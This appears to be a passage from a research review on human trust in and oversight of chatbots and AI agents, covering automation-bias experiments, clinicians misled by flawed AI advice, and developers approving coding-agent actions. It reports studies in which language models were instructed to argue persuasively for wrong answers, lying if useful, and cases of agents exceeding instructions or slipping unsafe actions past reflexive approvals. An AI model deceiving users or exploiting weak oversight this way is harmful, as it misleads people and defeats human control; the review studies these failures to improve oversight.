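The researchers tested PaperTrail with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each participant edited two drafts of about 300 words on Mars exploration, which a language model had written from four papers. They could question a chatbot about the papers, using PaperTrail for one draft and a simpler interface for the other. The simpler interface let them click on a sentence to see the passage it came from. The researchers measured reliance by how little of the draft each person changed, with a score of 1 meaning no changes.

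| | Simpler interface | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance on the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability of the interface | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Trust fell significantly, but reliance did not. Participants had been asked to aim for about 20 minutes per draft, and the chatbot took about 90 seconds to answer a new question. More than half complained about lack of time. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Like the students who turned to AI at 2 am, they could doubt a system and still have no convenient alternative.

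The researchers excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, for reasons such as rushing or entering gibberish. With only 26 people left and widely varying scores, the experiment could easily have missed a modest fall in reliance. The measure of reliance is also rough. Someone who checked the draft carefully and left it alone because it was sound would score as highly reliant, while someone who rewrote it badly would score as independent. PaperTrail also marked claims in the chatbot's answers rather than in the draft, so to improve the draft, participants had to ask about a doubtful passage, read the marked answer and then correct the draft themselves.

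Some of the fall in trust may have come from irritation with PaperTrail's interface rather than from the unsupported claims. People found the interface cluttered and less usable, and those who rated an interface as less usable also tended to trust the model less. PaperTrail's marks can also be wrong. On one test set, its method found only 62% of the claims it should have.

In contrast, Zheng and colleagues found that clarifying questions did not change people's general trust but led them to accept more recommendations without changes. As with older automation, trust ratings alone are a poor predictor of how people will use a chatbot.

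### What people question in real conversations

Experiments show people prepared answers and often ask whether they agree, whereas in everyday use people can carry on without deciding. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined how often people visibly questioned chatbots in two large collections of conversations that users had shared publicly or agreed to contribute. They used a language model to classify 368,644 user replies to answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation. A reply counted as checking if the user asked for evidence or confirmation, as challenging if the user disputed or corrected the answer, and as accepting otherwise.

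Users checked or challenged 29% of the answers. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such replies, users questioned about 70% of the answers or more. Conversations that began with a request for technical help were nearly three times as likely to be in that tenth as those that began with a writing task. This may be because users can see at once that an answer is wrong when its code won't run.

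The chatbots often cited authorities without giving people a source to check. About 32% of the answers seemed to refer to research, experts or reports, though the search also picked up many phrases that didn't. Only 1.3% contained a web address. Some links may have been lost when the conversations were saved. In the Perplexity records, for example, 40% of the answers that appeared to cite something had no source attached.

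Users were slightly more likely to question answers that expressed uncertainty. Relative to accepting such an answer, they were 10% more likely to check it and 4% more likely to challenge it. In conversations about technical help, they were more likely to check these answers but less likely to challenge them. This fits the idea that hedges prompt people to investigate before they reject an answer. But chatbots may hedge more on difficult questions, where people might question the answers anyway. The kind of request and its place in the conversation predicted users' reactions better than the features of the answer, though neither predicted them well.

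Biswas and Lin didn't assess whether the answers were correct, so their figures can't show how many of the accepted answers were wrong or how many of the challenges were justified. One person reviewed a sample of the replies that the model had labelled as checking or challenging and agreed with about nine in ten of the labels, but nobody measured how many such replies the model had missed. The analysis also left out answers that received no reply, including any that made a user give up on the chatbot.

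A transcript records only what people typed. Suppose a chatbot tells two people that applications for a grant close on Friday, citing an official notice, and both reply by asking for help with the form. Both replies count as accepting the answer, even though one person had already confirmed the date in the notice and the other had taken the chatbot's word for it.

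## A chatbot adviser that is always right, half right or always wrong

Someone who uses the same chatbot every day could learn how much to rely on it in general, as well as whether to believe a particular answer. Recent experiments tested this by giving people advisers with very different track records. For comparison, people in an older cockpit experiment could check an imperfect aid against accurate instruments but often didn't.

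### Missed events and wrong prompts in a simulated cockpit

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students tracked a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever the plane passed certain points on a map. Half had the computer aid, and the experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

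The aid gave the right prompt for 88 of the 100 events, no prompt for six and a wrong prompt for six. An omission error is failing to respond to a problem because the aid did not flag it. A commission error is following a wrong prompt without checking it, or despite contrary evidence.

| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events for which the aid gave the right prompt | 83.0 | 71.9 |
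| 6 events for which it gave no prompt | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events for which it gave a wrong prompt | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The figure of 6.0 is calculated from the others. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it didn't flag, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong prompts.

The aid still improved overall performance, because the students gained about 11 correct responses when it was right and lost about six when it failed. If they had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, it would have stopped helping once it failed on more than about one event in five.

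On average, these students estimated that 82% of the aid's prompts were correct, when the true figure was 94%. Those who thought more of its prompts were wrong made fewer errors of both kinds, and those who felt it had relieved them of responsibility made more.

In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka tested several remedies. Adding a second crew member, telling students they must verify every prompt, and displaying the word "Verify" made no significant difference. Teaching students about omission and commission errors reduced the number of wrong prompts they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but they missed just as many unflagged events.

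Professional pilots made commission errors too. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. The experimenters had reminded them that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Afterwards, the same pilots said the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

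### Five conversations and a track record

Chatbot users seldom have a perfectly accurate source to check its answers against, so they may have to judge the chatbot by how its earlier answers turned out. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do this in four experiments.

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool (it falls). Participants then discussed five of them with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

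The adviser in the first experiment was GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI. The researchers assigned it an answer to each question and told it to argue for that answer as persuasively as it could, lying if that helped. The 123 students who took part knew only that they were talking to "an advisor" that might not always be correct.

The adviser established a track record in the first four conversations by arguing for the correct answer in all four, in two or in none, depending on the student's group. After each conversation, the student saw the correct answer. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the student's original answer, and it was right about half the time regardless of its track record. The main measure was how many students switched to its answer.

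The fifth question was one that the student felt unsure about, with an average confidence of only 21%. She might have changed her answer even without advice, so Jones and colleagues estimated how often this would happen by chance:

chance of switching = (1 − *c*) ÷ 2

Here *c* is the student's confidence in her original answer, from 0 to 1. A student with no confidence is guessing and switches half the time by chance, and this rate falls to zero for a student who is certain. At a confidence of 0.21, the chance of switching is about 40%. This estimate may be too high, since people who are guessing might repeat their first guess. In that case, the advisers had more influence than the comparison with chance suggests.

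In the second experiment, another 128 students did the same thing but never saw the correct answers.

| Switched to the adviser's answer on a question they were unsure about | Adviser always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who saw the correct answers | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Students who did not | 90% | 88% | 89% |

The adviser's record had a large effect on how often students switched answers when they saw the correct answers, and almost no effect when they didn't. With feedback, the difference in switching rates between the always-right and always-wrong advisers was clearly significant. The half-right adviser's rate fell between the two but did not differ significantly from either, so its middle position is less certain.

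Even with feedback, 61% of students switched to the answer of an adviser that had been wrong on all four previous questions. On a two-choice question, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because students can choose the other answer. Since the adviser disagreed with them on the fifth question, its record was a reason to keep their original answers. But four errors don't prove that an adviser is always wrong, since one that is right half the time would make four errors in a row about one time in 16.

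The students had noticed the errors. They gave the always-wrong adviser an average of 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but most followed it anyway. They were unsure whether its errors were accidental or the result of instructions to mislead them.

A good record made students easier to mislead. When the adviser that had always been right argued for a false answer in the fifth conversation, 96% of students accepted it. Across all three groups, the share of students with the right answer to the fifth question fell from 51% before the conversation to 47% afterwards.

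### What students could learn without feedback

Students who never saw the correct answers could still detect some false claims. In their first conversation, before the adviser had a track record, those who disagreed with it switched to its answer 88% of the time when it was right and 54% when it was wrong. They felt very confident about these early questions, so they may have known enough to find weaknesses in a false argument. But students who had already heard four false arguments were just as willing as the others to follow the adviser in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may need outside confirmation before concluding that an adviser is unreliable.

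Each student had confidently answered two of the first four questions correctly and two incorrectly. The always-right adviser agreed with the two correct answers and disagreed with the other two, while the always-wrong adviser did the reverse. Either way, the student saw two agreements and two disagreements. She therefore had good reason to withhold judgement, because she could not identify a bad adviser by how often it disagreed with her.

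People who know a subject well can better judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them. If a user is right about 80% of the questions she feels sure of, an always-right adviser will agree with her on 80% of them and an always-wrong one on 20%. She could learn to tell the two apart without being given the answers. The results without feedback therefore apply best where confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, as it was in this study, where 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

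Jones and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which people learned, without feedback, which advisers were better. In one, the advisers guessed the dates of historical events, so someone who knew roughly when the US constitution was signed could spot an absurd guess. People can learn much less about an adviser from a two-choice answer, and a chatbot can make a wrong answer sound plausible.

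### Confident answers and one-line hints

The first two experiments took place at different times, so differences between the students could have contributed to the results. In the third experiment, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to see the correct answers or not. They also compared conversations with the adviser to one-line hints that gave its answer without reasons.

This time, the fifth question was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Only about 3% of students would have switched by chance, so the rates in the next table are not comparable with those for questions that students were unsure about.

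| Gave up a confident, correct answer | Adviser always right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, saw the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, did not see them | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, saw the correct answers | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, did not see them | 19% | 16% |

The chatbot's track record again mattered only when students received feedback. Without feedback, the always-wrong adviser persuaded slightly more students than the always-right one, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A rough calculation from the group sizes suggests that any true advantage of a perfect record without feedback was at most about ten percentage points. The observed advantage with feedback was 46 points. This is better evidence that track record matters little without feedback than the second experiment provided, because nearly everyone switched in that experiment and a good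 record could hardly have persuaded more.

Conversations were more persuasive than hints: overall, students switched answers 42% of the time after conversations and 17% after hints. With feedback, the odds of switching were about eight times as high for the always-right adviser as for the always-wrong one in conversations, and about five times as high for hints, but the difference between these effects was not significant. Students may simply have learned whether the adviser's answer was likely to be right, without forming any kind of relationship with the adviser.

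### Whether reliance starts high or builds up

Reliance was high from the start, although Jones and colleagues had expected people to distrust the adviser until it proved itself. In the first experiment, among students whose adviser disagreed with them, the share who switched to its answer rose from 80% in the first conversation to 95% by the fourth when the adviser was always right. The share fell from 77% to 54% for the half-right adviser and from 56% to 35% for the always-wrong one. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, reliance did not change systematically.

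The researchers conclude that trust in language models "appears to start high and is lost rather than gained". The students in the camouflaged-soldier studies likewise considered an automated aid trustworthy until they saw it make errors. The conclusion also fits the updating equation for the pasteurisation plant, if we assume that a fault lowers trust only when the operator learns of it.

However, the third experiment suggests that confirmed successes can increase reliance when people don't already rely heavily on an adviser. Among students who had seen that the always-right adviser's earlier answers were correct, 67% gave up a confident answer on its advice, compared with only 38% of those who hadn't. A good record may add little when people are already willing to defer, but much more when the advice contradicts something they feel sure about. Here the students' original answers were correct,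 so the extra reliance was overreliance.

### Human advisers with the same record

In the fourth experiment, 263 US adults recruited online made decisions with advice from either GPT-5 or another participant. The adviser had been right in either all four earlier conversations or only two, and everyone saw the correct answers. On the fifth question, participants were about 90% confident in their original answer, which was equally likely to be right or wrong.

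| Switched to the adviser's answer on a question they felt sure about | Adviser always right before | Half right before |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 55% |
| Another participant | 51% | 45% |

Only GPT-5 benefited significantly from a better record. Errors hurt it more than they hurt the human adviser, as in the work on algorithm aversion. Yet people followed GPT-5 when it was half right about as often as they followed the always-right human.

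A fall from high initial reliance explains part of this pattern but may not explain all of it. The planned comparison found no significant rise in switching between the first conversation with GPT-5 and the last one with its always-right version. But that comparison was biased against finding a rise, because GPT-5 had argued for the truth more often in the first conversation. When the researchers used only first conversations in which GPT-5 was equally likely to be assigned a true or false answer, switching rose significantly, from 74% to 90%. In a similar analysis that used all the first conversations, the rise fell just short of significance.

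The human advisers were also strangers whom the researchers had told to defend an answer, whether or not they believed it. Their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. When arguing for a correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5. One defended a correct answer about a balloon by claiming that helium made it "defy gravity". Feedback could therefore confirm that a human adviser's answer was right even though the explanation had given people reason to doubt it. For these reasons, the experiment can't show whether people would prefer GPT-5 to a knowledgeable human.

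Nobody told participants whether their adviser was a human or an AI. Of those who talked to GPT-5, 94% realised that it was an AI, but about half of those who talked to a human also thought they had an AI adviser. The results may therefore depend more on what the advisers wrote than on people's attitudes towards humans and machines.

### From an instructed persuader to an ordinary chatbot

Most of the participants in the first three experiments were young women studying at one US university, and nobody paid them for correct answers. Feedback also changed reliance among the older adults in the fourth experiment, but the researchers did not test a group of older adults without feedback.

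The questions were deliberately difficult. A pilot group got 47% of them right, slightly worse than guessing. Participants who considered themselves experienced in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade, perhaps because very few had advanced knowledge. People may still defend their beliefs better on subjects they know. Participants who enjoyed effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade.

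A larger difference from everyday use is that the advisers had instructions to win the argument, whereas an ordinary chatbot may hedge, or correct itself when challenged. The advisers gave up their assigned answer in only 4% of conversations. When they did, 8% of the people who had disagreed with them switched to that answer, compared with 71% when the advisers kept to it. A chatbot that readily admits mistakes should therefore mislead people less, as long as it doesn't also abandon correct answers under pressure.

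OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-4.5. GPT-5, which replaced it in the fourth experiment, never abandoned its assigned answer in 702 conversations. The researchers had removed the questions on which GPT-4.5 most often abandoned its answer, but GPT-4.5 had sometimes done so on the remaining questions too. This suggests that a newer model can be better at defending a false answer when instructed to.

A chatbot instructed to persuade also makes errors in an unusual pattern. Few chatbots are always wrong, and an ordinary one might be right 95% of the time on one subject and 85% on another. Its first four answers would all be correct 81% of the time on the first subject and 52% on the second, so even a user who learned every correct answer would often see no difference between the subjects after four conversations. Feedback let people distinguish the extreme advisers in these experiments, but they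 would need much more of it to distinguish realistic ones.

### Doctors with flawed AI advice

Wrong AI advice can also mislead doctors, who know more about their subject than the students knew about canoes and balloons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. Forty-four doctors with 20 hours of training in using AI each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

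Doctors offered unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered some flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the flawed advice affected only the three altered cases, it lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. The loss was probably larger among doctors who read the advice, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors would have done better with no advice than with advice that was wrong half the time.

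A system's own errors may be harder to recognise than inserted ones. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied 46 doctors working in dermatology. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and answered again. The doctors' accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

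When doctors were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 31 of 48 cases. Those who saw no support in the sources for the AI's wrong answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, but those who thought a source supported it kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The sources may have misled them, or doctors already leaning towards the AI's answer may have been quicker to see support for it.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy* and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) show why rates of automation bias can be hard to compare. In the second study, pathologists estimated whether the share of tumour cells in tissue samples was above or below 25%. They abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%, and a wrong judgement for correct advice in 29. Time pressure did not make automation bias more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The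 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Calculated this way, the rate in the dermatology study would be only 2% (17 of 736), even though doctors gave up 35% of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them with a wrong one.

All these figures concern advice that doctors could follow, so they correspond to commission errors. An omission error might occur when a chatbot leaves out a possible diagnosis and the doctor doesn't think of it either. Skitka's students missed far more events with an aid than without one, so it would be useful to test whether doctors overlook diagnoses in the same way.

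Extra information about accuracy can reduce the harm from wrong advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases using ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations again contained three inserted errors. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark. For each recommendation, this group was also shown a traffic light and a score, based on ratings by three other language models. It scored 7.6 points higher than the other group. The trial tested the two kinds of information together, so it can't show which helped.

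The traffic light works a little like feedback, because it comes from outside the system that gave the advice. But it only predicts whether the advice is correct and doesn't give the correct answer. Other models may easily spot an error that a researcher has inserted, yet share the mistakes that ChatGPT makes by itself. Relying on explanations is also risky. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an earlier randomised study in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

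### When professionals learn the right answer

Feedback on a chatbot's advice can be late, absent or ambiguous. Jones and colleagues point out that many things affect the outcome of a job application, so a rejection doesn't show whether the chatbot's suggestions were at fault.

Some professionals do get quick feedback. A programmer can run code and see whether it passes a test, though the test may miss some faults. An accountant can check whether two totals match, but may not learn for months that the tax authority disagrees with how she classified an expense.

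Doctors often get feedback on only some of their decisions. Suppose an AI system examines 1,000 moles, 20 of them melanomas, and flags 40, including 16 of the melanomas. If a dermatologist removes only the flagged moles and sends them to a laboratory, she learns that 24 of the 40 alarms were false, but she doesn't find out about the four missed melanomas unless those patients return.

Her records would show many false alarms and no missed melanomas. If she responded as people do in alarm experiments, she might become slower to act on the system's alarms while still trusting it when it doesn't flag a mole. She could correct this by having another specialist examine some of the unflagged moles, but only four of the 960 are melanomas, so the specialist would have to examine about 240 moles to find each melanoma.

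## People supervising AI agents that usually succeed

A doctor or student who consults a chatbot judges one answer at a time. An AI agent may search files, write code and send messages for many steps before it returns anything, so its user also has to decide when to check on it. The user can approve each action in advance, watch the agent and interrupt it, or review the finished work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at Microsoft, who used all three methods. The developers also supervised before the work began, by restricting what the agent could do or planning the task with it.

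Supervising an AI agent that usually succeeds is partly like watching the gauges in the 1993 flight simulation. In both cases, the automation usually works, the supervisor has other things to do, and most checks find nothing wrong. But anyone who looked at a faulty gauge could see that the pointer was out of range, while spotting an agent's mistake may require knowing what the user asked for and what the agent did ten steps earlier. A missed gauge fault also soon cleared, but an agent may build all its later work on a mistake.

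Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 reported incidents and concluded that what people can see, stop and undo depends on how much an agent does between the times they are involved. They note that earlier research on occasional supervision studied trained operators of automation with fixed functions, not ordinary users who delegate open-ended tasks.

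### Code that passes its checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people review an agent's finished work. They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake or when the AI had been doing well. Some did this deliberately, while others realised only after something went wrong. One said an invented citation "snapped me out of it".

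The researchers then gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks, such as adding up members' charges and refunds. A coding agent wrote each program. Two programs were correct, two had a defect that made them fail the built-in checks, and two had a silent defect, which the checks missed. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent. The researchers warned them in the instructions that code could pass the checks without meeting every requirement.

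Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Yet they had nearly always done some checking.

| How far participants got | Tasks with a silent defect (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond running the built-in checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
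| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without following this path. Most failures came from checks that were too general, such as rerunning the supplied example or telling the agent to check its code. In the billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could expose this by entering a $50 charge and a $50 refund, which should leave a balance of zero, but the supplied example might not reveal it. In five tasks, participants produced evidence of the defect without realising what it meant.

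Infrequent checking is therefore a poor explanation for most of these failures. Someone can spend ten minutes checking code and never test the part that is wrong. Skill seems to have mattered, since advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, though the study had only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

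Passed checks seem to have reassured people despite the warning. One participant explained, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Some developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues also treated passing tests as a guarantee. Giving people more relevant information may not be enough to correct this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

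Feedback may have helped more. After the first three programming tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They fixed 51% of the silent defects in the second half of the study, up from 28% in the first half. They did extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks exposed the defect. Practice could also explain the improvement.

Dissanayake and colleagues also looked for a shorter-lived effect of visible failures. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The researchers suggest that a failure makes people more careful and that the effect fades quickly, though they call this evidence preliminary because the second figure comes from six people. Those six may also have been weaker programmers. People who encountered the silent defect before that round's visible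 failure fixed 39%, and if fading care were the whole explanation, the six should have fixed about the same share rather than 9%.

The agent's first attempt was wrong in four of this study's six tasks, so it did not usually succeed. Participants saw two of these failures, which gave them more reason for suspicion than a reliable agent would. But they were doing short exercises with little at stake, and might have checked their own projects more carefully.

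### Approving one action at a time

Someone who approves an agent's actions in advance can prevent harm instead of repairing it, but the approval request may not contain enough information to judge the action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the problem is visible only in the file's history.

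In one study, 80 volunteers each approved or denied 12 requests, half of them unsafe. People approved 55% of the unsafe requests when they saw only a short description of the action. They approved 33% when they also saw the details of the action, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps, and 24% when the display linked those steps to their combined consequence. The difference between the last two could be due to chance. Both fuller displays raised the typical decision time from 16 seconds to 33 or more, which would add nearly half an hour over 100 requests.

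Letting people set rules in advance could reduce the number of requests. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's instructions. People who decided on every action blocked 60% of those seven. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked 40%, mainly because they chose "ask" for most rules and then approved two-thirds of the actions beyond the instructions when the agent asked.

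Approving an extra action can be reasonable. Most people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and some may have welcomed the travel insurance it offered to buy. The study measured whether people kept the agent to its instructions, which is a stricter standard than preventing harm.

### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Bad requests were common in both approval experiments, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test that is closer to the single-failure experiments with older automation. Anthropic paid for 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with Claude Code, its coding agent. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

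This fits the earlier finding that people who had other tasks were less likely to notice a single failure if it came late. Habituation, a weakening response to something repeated, may contribute to this. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes a brain-imaging study in which people's response to security warnings had already weakened the second time they saw them, and notes that attention recovers after a break.

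The testers were not working on their own code, so the command threatened nothing they cared about. Those who had already seen 50 requests may also have been people who clicked through quickly, so the decline may partly reflect differences between testers. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was making "auto mode" the default setting. In this mode, a separate classifier reviews actions in the user's place, and it blocked 89% of the same commands.

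These studies leave other predictions from the older experiments untested for AI agents. Bailey and Scerbo found with aircraft displays that people supervise more reliable systems less well, but none of these studies checked this by planting the same failure in agents of different reliability. They also did not test whether people catch more failures when an agent's reliability varies, or compare people who have other work with people who only watch the agent.

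### How supervision changes with experience

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of its plans. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve requests by reflex. But a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if only the other 3% were harmful, and a user may reject a plan because she has changed her mind.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work the agent does between starting and stopping), compared with 5% among users with about ten sessions.

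Anthropic concludes that experienced users shift from approving actions to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. The rise in automatic approval could also reflect complacency or justified trust.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Complacency | Users miss more serious errors, and those errors cost more than the abandoned checks would have |
| Justified trust | Errors are so rare or cheap that the abandoned checks would have cost more |
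| Another way of monitoring | Users still catch as large a share of serious errors, early enough to limit the damage |

Counts of approvals and interruptions don't show what share of an agent's mistakes users catch, because they leave out the mistakes nobody caught. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 10% of new users' turns, and they stop half of those mistakes by interrupting 5% of turns. Experienced users give it harder tasks, so it makes a mistake in 30% of their turns, and they interrupt 9%. They interrupt nearly twice as often as new users but stop at most 30% of the mistakes. Anthropic acknowledges that harder tasks may explain part of the rise in interruptions it observed. People also interrupt for other reasons, such as when the agent is slow or has already given them enough help.

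Researchers could distinguish the explanations by having experts examine a random sample of finished work, including work that users accepted without checking. They would need to record how much harm each error caused and when, if ever, the user found it. They should also follow the same people over time, since users who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

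Developers' own accounts suggest a mix of lax approval and active oversight. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. About a third said they had become less careful with requests over time, and 21% approved them by default. But 69% interrupted or redirected agents during the work, and 52% checked the result afterwards. One interviewed developer said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests", so frequent approval can reflect fatigue as well as trust.

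*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of agents harming files. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned off approval requests. But like accident investigations, such reports leave out the sessions that ended safely.

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used auto mode unless the user or an administrator chose otherwise. This may make future usage figures harder to interpret, because the new default could raise automatic approval further without any change in users' trust.

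### How often an agent should ask

An agent that asks about every action wastes its user's time, but one that waits until the end may have to redo nearly everything because of an early mistake. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025; presented at CHI 2026) describes a model for choosing when, between these extremes, an agent should pause for its user to check its work. The model is based on a study of eight people, who usually checked the result, looked for the first wrong step, explained the correction and waited while the agent redid the work.

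If the user knows that everything up to step *i* is correct and next checks at step *j*, the expected time to finish is:

T(*i*, *j*) = C + P(no error) × R(*j*) + Σ P(first error at *m*) × [D + F + W + R(*m* − 1)]

C is the time a check takes. R(*j*) is the shortest expected time to finish once the user knows that the first *j* steps are correct. The sum covers every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. D is the time to find the error, F the time to explain the correction, and W the time to redo steps *m* to *j*. The model works backwards from the end of the task and picks the checkpoints that minimize the expected time to finish.

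A simplified example shows the main trade-off. An agent takes ten steps and makes at most one mistake, and the user always checks the result at the end. An extra check after step 5 would take her 30 seconds. If the agent has made a mistake by then, the extra check saves her the time she would lose by finding it at the end. She would lose five minutes if the agent only had to redo the last five steps, or two hours if it had already sent customers the wrong invoices.

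| Chance of a mistake at each step (invented) | Chance of a mistake in the first five steps | Average saving if finding it late costs 5 minutes | Average saving if finding it late costs 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 123 seconds | 49 minutes |
| 2% | 9.6% | 29 seconds | 12 minutes |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.5 seconds | 36 seconds |

The extra check is clearly worthwhile with the least reliable agent. With the most reliable one, it is barely worthwhile, and only if finding the mistake late wastes two hours.

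These savings assume that a check always reveals the mistake, as in Zhou and colleagues' model. If the user caught only 39% of mistakes, the share of silent defects that the programmers fixed, the saving would fall from 36 seconds to 14 and the check would no longer be worthwhile. Frequent requests might also make the user less likely to catch a mistake, as needless alarms can slow people's response to true ones. A schedule that assumes every check succeeds may therefore interrupt the user too often.

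In an experiment with 48 people, Zhou and colleagues compared the model's checkpoints with a single check at the end. Participants supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images or played a cooking game. The checkpoints reduced the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.5%), and 81% of participants preferred them. They reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

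Every task in the time comparison contained an error, but at the agents' assumed accuracy, about a third of tasks would have none. The experiment therefore probably overstates the average time saved, even for these agents. With an agent that usually succeeds, most extra checks would only add time.

An agent can also ask whenever it lacks information, rather than on a schedule. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can search for missing information or ask a person for it. If asking is a small burden, the agent should ask at once and keep searching while it waits. If asking is a large burden, it should search for longer first. Claude Code already asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, according to Anthropic. But asking helps only when the agent detects that something is missing or unclear. It might never ask about a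 silent defect like the one in the billing task, where the instructions were clear but the code ignored refunds.
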